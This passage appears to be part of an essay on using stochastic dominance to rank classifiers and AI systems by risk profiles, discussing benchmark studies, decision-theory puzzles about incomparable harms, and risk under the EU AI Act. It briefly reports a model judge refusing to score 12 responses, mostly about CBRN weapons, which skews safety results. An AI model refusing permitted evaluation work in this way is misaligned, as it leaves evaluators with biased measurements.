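In the sample, three of the seven classifiers were on the GSD-front: the random forest (the most accurate), nearest neighbours (the fastest to train) and the decision tree (the fastest to predict). The decision tree dominated the other four. By contrast, all seven were on the Pareto front, and a test based on first-order dominance showed no significant differences.

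The support vector machine shows how much the ranking depends on treating accuracy as cardinal. It was more accurate than the tree on 41 of the 80 data sets, but its average accuracy was lower because its losses were larger on average than its wins. GSD takes the size of those losses into account. Under the least favorable utility function, the tree led by only 0.0125, the weight of one data set in 80, so a few different results could have removed its lead.

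A single tree rarely beats gradient boosting, and Jansen and colleagues discuss why it did here. One reason is that their measures include speed as well as accuracy. Another is that OpenML users choose their own settings, so the results don't show each classifier at its best. Similarly, a system's risk profile for harms reflects how people actually ran it, so a good system can look dangerous if its users were careless.

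### When a test fails to reject

The second comparison in the 2024 study tested a new classifier, based on compressed sets of rules, against five established ones to see how well its accuracy held up on imperfect data. Jansen and colleagues measured accuracy on 62 data sets, then measured it again after randomly replacing about 20 per cent of the input values, and did the same with the labels. Because the choice of 20 per cent was arbitrary, they sorted the two accuracies on damaged data into ordered categories.

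Four of the five established classifiers had better averages than the new one on all three measures. For example, the support vector machine averaged .849 on clean data, .782 with damaged inputs and .778 with damaged labels, against .781, .731 and .735 for the new classifier. But only the random forest dominated the new classifier in the sample. A better average does not guarantee dominance on ordinal measures, because the dominating system must do at least as well on every upper set of grades. Under at least one admissible utility function, the new classifier was ahead of the support vector machine by .079.

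To place the new classifier on the GSD-front, the tests had to reject five hypotheses, each stating that one of the established classifiers dominated it. They rejected none. Four of the five did not dominate the new classifier even in the sample, so the failure to reject does not prove that all five dominate it. The decision tree fell short of dominance by .103, more than any other rival, but the test still did not reject the hypothesis that it dominates, because shuffled data produced shortfalls that large too often.

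Jansen and colleagues correctly state in their main text that they cannot rule out that the established classifiers dominate the new one. Likewise, a vendor that fails to reject the hypothesis that its system dominates a rival has not shown that its system is less harmful.

### Human and machine text

Garces Arias and colleagues asked whether human writing still offers anything that machine-generated text does not. They took 50 prompts from two collections, WikiText and Wikinews, and obtained six continuations of each. One was the original human text, and the language model Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the other five. Each of those five used a different decoding strategy, which is the rule for selecting the next word from the model's probabilities. For example, beam search keeps track of the five most probable continuations, while top-k sampling draws at random from the 50 most probable next words.

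Each of the 300 texts had one cardinal measure and two ordinal ones. The cardinal measure was Q*Text, an automatic score that combines how predictable a text is, how varied its wording is and how well it fits the prompt. The ordinal measures were ratings from 1 to 5 by two of the paper's authors, who did not know which texts humans had written.

It is doubtful that Q*Text is cardinal. Its developers chose its nine parameters to maximize its rank correlation with human ratings. A rank correlation depends only on order, so the ratings could guide how the score orders texts but not how far apart it places them. Squaring the score would leave the correlation unchanged but could change the order of the average scores.

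The two raters often disagreed. Their ratings were within one point of each other for 82.7 per cent of the texts, but that is not a very demanding standard on a five-point scale. Their weighted kappa was .324, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

GSD can handle such disagreement without averaging the ratings, because it treats each rater as a separate ordinal dimension. But adding a second rater can only remove dominance relations, so the more the raters disagree, the easier it is for any source of text to stay on the GSD-front.

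Garces Arias and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that human text is not on the front, meaning that at least one of the five decoding strategies dominates it. To reject this at the 5 per cent level, they had to reject dominance by each strategy in a separate test. They did so in all five tests and therefore placed human text on the front.

The result holds only under slight contamination. Four of the five rejections hold if at most one of the 50 prompts is atypical, and the fifth holds for up to three. The overall conclusion requires all five, so it holds only if at most one prompt is atypical. By the contamination formula, the weakest test exceeded its threshold by more than 2/49 (about .041) but no more than 4/48 (about .083).

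Such contamination is quite possible here, because the prompts came from two sources and the raters may have changed their standards as they read more texts. The paper also acknowledges that authors may judge quality differently from ordinary readers. Hiding the source of each text reduces the risk of favouritism, but experts in text generation may still recognise a machine's style.

The result is modest even if sound, because human writing can be on the front without dominating any of the five strategies. The study used a small model and well-established strategies, so it provides no evidence about the best machine text of 2026.

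### Toxicity as a single score

IBM's *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* came closer to measuring harm by testing five language models (three sizes of Llama 2, plus MPT 30B and Falcon 40B) for toxic output. Each model wrote ten continuations for each of about 10,000 toxic prompts and 10,000 harmless ones. The Perspective API, an automatic service, scored the roughly 200,000 continuations per model for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats.

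The study combined the six scores into one number before it tested for dominance. It replaced each score with its percentile among the outputs of all the models, then took a weighted geometric mean. With two measures of equal weight, an output at the 90th percentile on one and the 10th on the other receives

√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3,

while an output at the 50th percentile on both receives 0.5.

Percentiles depend only on order, so this first step would work for grades as well as for numbers. The geometric mean is the problem because it sets an exchange rate between the measures and makes the comparison of two outputs depend on which other models are in the pool. If one output is at the 80th and 30th percentiles and another is at the 50th on both, their combined scores are .49 and .50. A new model could then double the pool with outputs that all rank above these two on the first measure and below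 them on the second. The first output would move to the 40th and 65th percentiles and the other to the 25th and 75th. Their scores would become .51 and .43, which reverses their order although neither output has changed.

For each pair of models, the study then computed a violation ratio. It squared the gap between the two models' combined scores at each percentile and added up the squares. A model's violation ratio is the share of that total from percentiles where the model was behind, so it is 0 if the model dominates and 1 if the other model does.

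Squaring the gaps gives large differences more weight. One of the earlier systems lost $1,000 in 1 use out of 100 and nothing otherwise, while its rival lost $100 every time. With plain areas, the ratio against the first system was .08. With squared gaps, the total in the first system's favor is 0.99 × 100² = 9,900 and the total against it is 0.01 × 900² = 8,100, so the ratio rises to 8,100 / 18,000 = .45.

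The study ranked the models by averaging each one's violation ratios against its rivals, with the lowest average first. This produces a ranking even if no model dominates another. With only two systems, the one whose ratio is below .5 comes first, so the system that risks a $1,000 loss would rank ahead with its ratio of .45. A reader who saw only the final ranks could not tell this result from dominance.

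First- and second-order dominance gave the same ranking of the five models. On the continuations alone, MPT was the least toxic, followed by Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon and Llama 2 70B. When the service scored each prompt together with its continuation, Falcon rose from fourth place to second.

MPT's overall lead also depends on using equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts, a mix that few real uses would match. On the continuations alone, MPT did best after toxic prompts and Llama 2 7B did best after harmless ones.

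A second experiment used eight automatic measures to compare how well 12 models followed 5,000 instructions. The second-order ranking agreed with one based on ChatGPT's scores for about 86 per cent of pairs. It differed from the ranking by mean win rate, a common statistic that counts how often a model beats the others but ignores by how much. Flan-T5 came sixth by win rate but close to last by the other methods. Its worst outputs were very poor, and second-order dominance takes this into account.

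### Keeping the measures together

Rioux and colleagues avoid combined scores by applying the coupling definition of first-order dominance to all the measures jointly. To test whether one model dominates another, they pair the two models' outputs and assign a penalty for each measure on which the first model does worse. They use optimal transport to find the pairing with the lowest total penalty. If that penalty is zero, the first model dominates.

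If the cost is not zero, dividing it by the minimum cost of matching the two distributions when differences in both directions count gives a violation ratio for several measures at once. Systems P and Q, which have the same rates of privacy and safety failures, provide a simple test. Each dimension scores 1 if it is intact and 0 if it fails, and the cost is the size of any shortfall.

- For P to dominate Q, each of P's double failures needs a partner, and even the best partner does better on one dimension. The cost is 1/3.
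- For Q to dominate P, Q has to match P's additional faultless outcomes with single failures. The cost is again 1/3.
- When differences in both directions count, the cheapest pairing costs 2/3.

The ratio is therefore a half in each direction, whereas separate tests would report a tie.

With many measures, the exact calculation is slow and needs a great deal of data, so Rioux and colleagues smooth the cost and add a term that favors more random pairings. The smoothed cost of a shortfall z is log(1 + e^(βz)), which is never exactly zero. They set β to 0.2 for their comparison of language models. If one model always scored 1 on a measure and another always scored 0, the better model's violation ratio would be

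0.598/(0.598 + 0.798) ≈ .43,

although it dominates completely. Such ratios can still put models in order, but a reader can't interpret them as the extent of a violation. A larger β would bring the ratio closer to zero.

Rioux and colleagues applied the method to the same 12 models, this time with nine measures. Their ranking was closer to ChatGPT's than the rankings from combined scores were, and it was stable in fairly small samples. They suggest this is because the method captures how the measures depend on each other. That is plausible, but ChatGPT's ranking is an imperfect standard, and the comparison covers only one collection of instructions.

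The joint method also still depends on an exchange rate between measures because it adds up shortfalls across all of them. Multiplying one measure by ten makes its shortfalls count for more. Exact dominance doesn't depend on these units, but the violation ratio does, and so does any ranking based on it. Grades would have to be converted to numbers before the method could use them. IBM's percentiles avoid this difficulty but merge the measures. GSD neither assigns numbers to grades nor merges the measures, but it leaves some systems unranked.

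### Rating harms without dominance

Two recent methods rate harms without testing for dominance. One of them, SHARP (2026), compares 11 language models on 901 prompts by their mean risk and their tail risk, meaning the risk in the worst cases. Second-order dominance would require one model to have a better average than another over every worst share of cases, from the single worst case to the whole sample. A mean and one tail figure check only two of these shares, although they are much easier to report.

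A tail comparison sometimes needs no numerical scale. In every 100 uses, the worst 5 for system A are 1 grave harm, 2 serious harms and 2 minor ones, while the worst 5 for system C are 2 grave harms and 3 serious ones. A's tail is better on every scoring that respects the order of the grades, even though A and C are incomparable overall. This holds for larger tails up to the worst 7 per cent. Tails beyond that include some of C's harmless uses, and in the worst 10 per cent the result again depends on whether a serious and a grave harm together are worse than five minor ones.

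Such a result depends on few observations. If the tail is the worst 5 per cent, 901 prompts give only about 45 tail cases per model.

AI Harmonics (2025) starts from the ordinal severity of harms in reported incidents. Incident reports can include harms that no test anticipated, but they cover only the uses that went wrong. Ten reports about a system may come from a thousand uses or a billion, so incident data alone cannot supply a risk profile.

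Incident reports leave out harmless uses, and this can change a ranking. Of the uses that go wrong, 30 per cent of A's are serious or grave and 10 per cent are grave, compared with 71 per cent and 29 per cent of C's. A would therefore dominate C on incident reports alone. But C goes wrong less often, so neither system dominates the other once harmless uses are included.

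## Whether the ranking may decide between AI systems

A buyer who learns that system X strictly dominates system Y still needs a reason to choose X. The natural argument has four premises:

1. Only the probabilities of the outcomes matter.
2. X is the better choice if its expected utility is at least as high as Y's under every compatible utility function and higher under at least one.
3. The grades, the amounts and the list of harms capture what matters about each outcome.
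4. Both risk profiles describe the same use, with the same exposure and the same unit of risk.

Philosophers have challenged the first two with cases where outcomes are incomparable, as mixed harms often are. The other two concern measurement, and an evaluator can violate them without noticing.

### Judging by probabilities or prompt by prompt

Stochasticism is Russell's name for the view that two options are equally good if they have the same probabilities of the same outcomes. Using couplings to rank systems depends on this view, because a coupling may pair one system's outcome with an outcome the other system produces on a different prompt.

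*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) presents a puzzle, now known as opaque sweetening, that challenges this view. Suppose two systems receive two equally common prompts and fail on both. A privacy failure leaks someone's address, and a safety failure recommends the wrong dose of a drug. The evaluator ranks neither failure above the other, and a difference of one dollar doesn't change that.

| System | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
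|---|---|---|
| V | Privacy failure, $10 lost | Safety failure, $10 lost |
| W | Safety failure, $9 lost | Privacy failure, $9 lost |

W strictly dominates V, even by first-order dominance, because it has the same mix of failures and each costs a dollar less. But W's result isn't better than V's on prompt 1 or prompt 2, so an evaluator who prefers W knows in advance that they won't prefer its result on either prompt.

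Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss a principle they call Statewise Maximality, which would excuse the evaluator from preferring W. Under this principle, if in every state of the world a person may rationally lack a preference for one option's outcome over the other's, they may also lack a preference for that option. Hare argues for it by appealing to better information. Someone who could see which prompt was coming would not prefer W, so it seems permissible not to prefer W now.

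*Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (Schoenfield 2014) argues that all existing decision theories based on sets of value functions violate a constraint that any satisfactory theory must meet. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield) defends a similar principle, Competitiveness, which permits any option whose outcome in every state is no worse than those of the alternatives. It uses this principle to argue against prospectism, Hare's proposal that an option is permissible only if some way of completing the person's preferences gives it the highest expected utility. With two options, prospectism works much like GSD, because it rules out an option that has lower expected utility under every completion.

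Bales and colleagues object that prospectism treats two very different choices alike. A copy of V that failed in the same way on each prompt but cost $9 instead of $10 would be better than V on both prompts, whereas W is better than V on neither. Yet W and the copy would have identical risk profiles. The case for W also depends on the two prompts being equally common. If prompt 1 made up 51 per cent of uses, W would cause more safety failures than V and no longer dominate it, while the copy still would.

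That sensitivity is less damaging than it looks, because the verdict should disappear when the prompts are out of balance. Someone who thinks safety failures are far worse than privacy failures then has a reason to prefer V.

Schoenfield also accuses those who insist on W of an "expected-value fetish". Lederman (2023) recounts in *Of marbles and matchsticks* that the philosopher Ralf Bader answered that the verdict follows from stochastic dominance alone and needs no expected values. Francis and Gustafsson reply to the argument from better information with another coin toss. One bet pays an extra dollar on heads and another pays it on tails. You should be indifferent between them before the toss, even though a fully informed person would not be. We can't adopt every attitude we know we would have with full information, so the argument's defenders need a reason for adopting this one.

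They also offer a direct argument for W. It assumes that preferences are transitive and that prompts on which two systems give the same result can be ignored. It also assumes that swapping two outcomes between equally likely prompts makes no difference if one outcome is at least as good as the other in every respect. Take four imaginary systems and three equally common prompts, with costs the same throughout:

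| System | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Privacy fails | Safety fails | Both fail |
| G₂ | Both fail | Safety fails | Privacy fails |
| G₃ | Safety fails | Both fail | Privacy fails |
| G₄ | Safety fails | Privacy fails | Both fail |

Each row differs from the one above it by a single swap between a double failure and a single failure. These outcomes are comparable, so the evaluator is indifferent at each step, and therefore between G₁ and G₄. G₁ and G₄ agree on prompt 3, and without that prompt they differ only by a swap between a privacy failure and a safety failure. The evaluator must therefore be indifferent to that swap too, even though the two failures are incomparable. Swapping V's failures thus makes no difference, so W, which also saves a dollar on each, is better than V.

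An opponent can object that the assumption about swaps nearly assumes the conclusion. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the assumption covers only comparable outcomes, where nobody had questioned reasoning from probabilities. The opponent has to give up transitivity or let prompts with identical results affect the choice, and I find neither option easy.

The puzzle is weaker still for a deployed system, which answers both prompts many times, so that the two prompts are parts of one total outcome. Over a million uses, chance will typically make one prompt about 1,000 uses more common than the other. W might then cause 1,000 more safety failures than V and 1,000 fewer privacy failures, but it would also save $1 million, or $1,000 for each failure that changes kind. The savings per changed failure grow with the number of uses, and they may well persuade an evaluator who was unmoved by one dollar.

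The order of prompts matters if different people send them. If patients send prompt 1 and journalists send prompt 2, choosing W moves the wrong doses from the journalists to the patients. An evaluator who cares about that can test for dominance within each group or record the group as part of the outcome.

### Agreement among utility functions

Even if only probabilities matter, it may seem odd to prefer one option when none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the other. Francis and Gustafsson describe a job with two pay options. The plain option is $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The mystery option gives an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days.

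On average, the mystery option gives $150,000 and 30 days, so the plain option is better on both salary and holiday. If both are cardinal, GSD ranks the plain option strictly above the mystery option. But the plain package isn't better than either of the mystery option's possible packages, since one has more holiday and the other more money. GSD therefore violates Negative Dominance, the principle that anyone who prefers one option to another must prefer at least one outcome of the first to at least one outcome of the second.

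Lederman defends the principle with the example of Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. Depending on a coin toss, she will either gain four matchsticks and lose two marbles, or gain four marbles and lose two matchsticks. She gains one of each on average, but she doesn't prefer either trade to what she has. Offered both trades and the status quo, she could choose any of the three. Lederman argues that it would be bizarre if she had to prefer the coin toss to the status quo. Neither trade explains that preference and she doesn't value coin tosses in themselves, so nothing seems to explain it.

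But Lederman also shows that the preference is hard to avoid. Each prize is written as (matchsticks, marbles), and Mira is assumed to value each kind of object linearly and to be neutral about risk.

1. She is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same is true for marbles.
2. She should then be indifferent between what she has and an equal chance of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4), which mixes the two bets.
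3. Adding four marbles to the second prize and four matchsticks to the last improves the bet. Its prizes are now (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4).
4. Two of these prizes include four marbles and average (−2, 4). The other two include four matchsticks and average (4, −2). Replacing each pair by its average gives the original coin toss, so she should prefer the toss to what she has.

Steps 2 and 4 use Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, preserves their order. Any ranking by agreement among expected utilities satisfies Independence, so GSD can't also satisfy Negative Dominance. Lederman describes an alternative that takes averages only when all the prizes are comparable with each other. A companion paper, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), shows that a theory of this kind is consistent, but such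 a theory violates Independence.

How much this counts against GSD depends on why the outcomes are incomparable. The plain package beats $100,000 with 55 days if a day of holiday is worth less than $3,000, and it beats $200,000 with 5 days if a day is worth more than about $1,333. Every possible rate meets at least one of these conditions, so the plain package always beats at least one package in the gamble, even if we don't know which. An evaluator who believes that some rate is correct, but doesn't know which, therefore has no reason to worry about Negative Dominance. Lederman grants that a similar explanation makes the preference easier to accept, but points out that people who think no correct rate exists can't use it.

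The conflict also requires at least two cardinal dimensions. With one amount of money and any number of grades, a strict ranking under the standard R₂ always satisfies Negative Dominance. Suppose instead that X strictly dominates Y although no outcome of X is better than any outcome of Y. Their outcomes can be paired so that X's grades are at least as good in every pair. Since no outcome of X is better, X must lose at least as much money as Y in every pair, and strictly more wherever its grades are better. But X's average loss is no higher than Y's, so the losses must be equal in every pair, and so must the grades. X and Y would then tie, which contradicts the assumption that X strictly dominates Y.

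Even with several cardinal dimensions, Negative Dominance will rarely rule out a comparison of real systems. If X is sometimes harmless and costs nothing, and Y ever does harm, then X has an outcome better than one of Y's. One such pair of outcomes is enough to satisfy the principle, which is a weakness. If both pay options gain the same 1 per cent chance of $300,000 with 60 days, Negative Dominance no longer forbids preferring the plain option, even though the addition favors neither.

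### Whether the grades mean the same thing

A dominance ranking based on harm grades stays the same under any order-preserving relabelling of the grades, but only if the same relabelling applies to both systems. The ranking may be wrong if, for example, one team grades system A and a more lenient team grades system B, recording one in three of B's harms a grade too low.

| System | At least minor | At least serious | Grave |
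|---|---|---|---|
| A | .100 | .030 | .010 |
| B, graded as strictly as A | .120 | .040 | .010 |
| B, graded leniently | .093 | .030 | .007 |

A strictly dominates B when the grading standards match, but the strict dominance reverses when they differ. To prevent this reversal, the same assessors should grade both systems' outputs without knowing which system produced them.

Harms to rights are especially hard to grade consistently. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that a privacy violation may leave no visible evidence, and that its severity can depend on how the affected person perceives it. An assessor also has to decide how far to trace the consequences. If one team counts only the leaked address and another includes the stalking that followed, they are grading different harms.

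Language models now do much of this grading. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) compared two model judges with two human raters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judges' agreement with the humans was .78 and .79, and the humans' agreement with each other was .82. Agreement was lower for harmful manipulation, at .66 and .71. One judge also refused to score 12 of the sampled responses, 10 of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a judge tends to refuse the worst outputs, leaving them out makes a system look safer than it is.

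Leaving a harm off the list can also create a strict ranking that the full list would not support, but it can't reverse one that the full list would support. If Y dominated X on every harm, it would also dominate X on any shorter list. If a buyer discovers a missing harm, an earlier ranking of X above Y is therefore unsettled until someone measures that harm.

The comparison should also include benefits, because a system that refuses every request may dominate all other systems on the harms it causes and still be useless. An evaluator can compare only systems that are equally useful, or add usefulness as another dimension, which leaves more pairs unranked.

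### One reply or a year of use

Gasiola and colleagues point out that the probability of harm depends on how the event is defined. The chance that a single interaction causes harm may be tiny, while the chance that at least one interaction in a year causes harm is close to 1. If a system causes grave harm once in a million independent uses, the probability of at least one grave harm in ten million uses is more than 99.99 per cent.

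When two systems have the same number of independent uses, changing the unit in this way preserves first-order dominance on grades, but it can greatly change the size of the differences. Compare A and C by the worst harm in 100 uses:

| Chance that the worst harm is | A, one use | C, one use | A, 100 uses | C, 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least minor | .10 | .07 | .99997 | .9993 |
| At least serious | .03 | .05 | .952 | .994 |
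| Grave | .01 | .02 | .634 | .867 |

The systems remain incomparable, but C's advantage falls from .03 to less than .001, while its disadvantage on grave harm rises from .01 to .23. A buyer who looks only at single uses could reasonably hesitate between them. Over 100 uses, C's only advantage is a slightly better chance of causing no harm at all. (The worst grade ignores how many lesser harms occur, so a buyer who cares about their number needs to count them too.)

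The ranking can reverse when people use one system more than the other. A dominates B per use, but if people use A 50% more often than B, then B dominates A on the worst harm of the year. Whether to compare the systems per use or per year depends on what the extra uses of A replace. If they replace uses of a more harmful system, counting them against A is a mistake. If A is so cheap that people use it for tasks nobody would otherwise have attempted, the harm from those uses is part of the harm that choosing A will cause.

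The test must also match the kind of use the buyer intends. Emmerson and colleagues tested models on reworded prompts and again in simulated deployments with background documents and pressure to complete a task. Gemma 4 31B scored 78.5 for safety on the reworded prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.6. In the simulated deployments, Gemma fell to 66.2 while Llama stayed at 72.3. A buyer who used the reworded-prompt scores to choose between the two for a similar deployment would have picked Gemma, which scored lower in the simulated deployments.

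### Risk in the EU AI Act

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The Act applies this definition to health, safety and fundamental rights, but neither the Act nor the European Commission's guidelines provide a method for calculating risk. Gasiola and colleagues examine what each part of the definition could mean.

For severity, Gasiola and colleagues recommend an ordinal assessment of how far a system interferes with the rights at stake. Money is a suitable measure of harm to the right to property but not to freedom of expression or the rule of law, although courts do sometimes award damages for violated rights. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission to pay €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that a series of court decisions could show how judges weigh different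 rights. Such decisions give an order, but not the sizes of the steps between grades unless judges also compare one difference with another, which is the kind of comparison R₂ records.

The most familiar way to combine probability and severity is expected risk, the average severity weighted by probability. Calculating it requires a number for each severity grade. When one system first-order dominates another, a regulator can compare their expected risks without choosing those numbers.

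Gasiola and colleagues think expected risk is not enough on its own, because an extremely severe but improbable harm can receive a low score. They read the Act as putting severity first. It prohibits some practices, such as real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces (with exceptions), because of how severely they interfere with rights. It considers probability later, for example when a provider argues that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk in its actual use.

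First-order dominance never contradicts this reading, because the dominating system is no more likely to cause harm at or above any given grade of severity. The reading also ranks some pairs that dominance leaves unranked, such as A and C. Both can cause grave harm, but C does so twice as often, so a regulator who looks first at grave harm will prefer A.

GSD can conflict with the judgment of a regulator who puts severity first, because it averages the cardinal amounts. It ranked a rare loss of $1,000,000 as better than a certain loss of $101. Such a regulator could instead sort financial losses into ordered bands. The rare loss would then no longer dominate the certain one, because it is more likely to reach the top band.

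A dominance ranking is especially well suited to Article 7, which lets the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list. The Commission must show that a new use poses a risk equivalent to or greater than that of uses already listed. If a listed use dominates the new one, the new use is at least as risky under every admissible valuation.

Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose whichever interpretation gives their systems a lower classification. A provider might collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Ranking by dominance prevents providers from choosing convenient severity scores, but they can still influence the result in other ways. For example, a vendor whose system is dominated could persuade the evaluator to add a harm on which that system does better, and this one advantage would make the two systems incomparable. The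 evaluator should therefore fix the list of harms, the grades and the unit of risk before seeing any results.

### Better and good enough

A regulator must often decide whether a system is acceptable, and comparing it with another system can't settle that. System A may dominate system B even though both cause grave harm in 1 use out of 100. If the highest acceptable rate is 1 in 10,000, neither should be in service. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the remaining risk at an acceptable level, and a provider doesn't meet that duty just because its system is less harmful than a bad competitor.

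Dominance can help once the regulator has judged some risk profile acceptable for a given purpose. Any system that dominates this profile in the same use is also acceptable, provided that it is at least as useful. If a system is too dangerous, so is every equally useful system that it dominates. But a system that dominates an unacceptable one may or may not be acceptable.

The systems being ranked must have the same purpose, because purpose affects what counts as acceptable. Gasiola and colleagues describe the Act as weighing harm against a system's purpose, and then the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace but permits it for medical or safety reasons. Two systems with identical risk profiles can therefore belong in different legal classes.

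The Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues, uses average scores rather than a dominance ranking. It scores 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, grouped under four risks from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Users can switch between a mean score and a worst-case score. The worst-case score takes a model's lowest result on each item across several versions of the prompt, then averages these over the items.

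Switching from the mean to the worst case lowers the models' scores by between 14 and 37 points. Some of that drop would occur even if no version of an item were harder than the others. If a model failed at random on 10 per cent of prompts and each item had five versions, its mean score would be 90 and its worst-case score about 59. The worst-case score therefore depends on how many versions the evaluators try. It also still averages across items, so a single catastrophic answer has little effect on it.

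Switching from mean to worst-case scores can also change the order of the models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have almost the same mean score, 72.4 and 72.3, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 50.3. Neither model's results dominate the other's on every item, because a model that did so would score at least as high on both measures. Agreement between the two measures would not establish dominance, just as agreement between a mean and a single tail figure would not.

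Another control sets how much a model's capability counts against it. With s for the safety score, c for capability and w for the chosen weight, the combined score is

s¹⁻ʷ × (100 − c)ʷ.

One model might have a safety score of 90 and a capability of 60, and another 70 and 30. At w = 0 the first leads by 90 to 70, but at w = 0.5 the second leads by 70 to 60. A dominance ranking that treated capability as a source of risk would leave this pair unranked. The dashboard instead lets users see how the weight decides the order, which is more informative than a fixed score if they try several settings.

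The dashboard also gives each model a letter grade, from F− to A+, that doesn't depend on the other models. Emmerson and colleagues state that the index does not certify models as safe or compliant, but a reader could easily mistake a high grade for a safety certificate. Of the 21 users they surveyed, 20 said they understood what the displayed score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.
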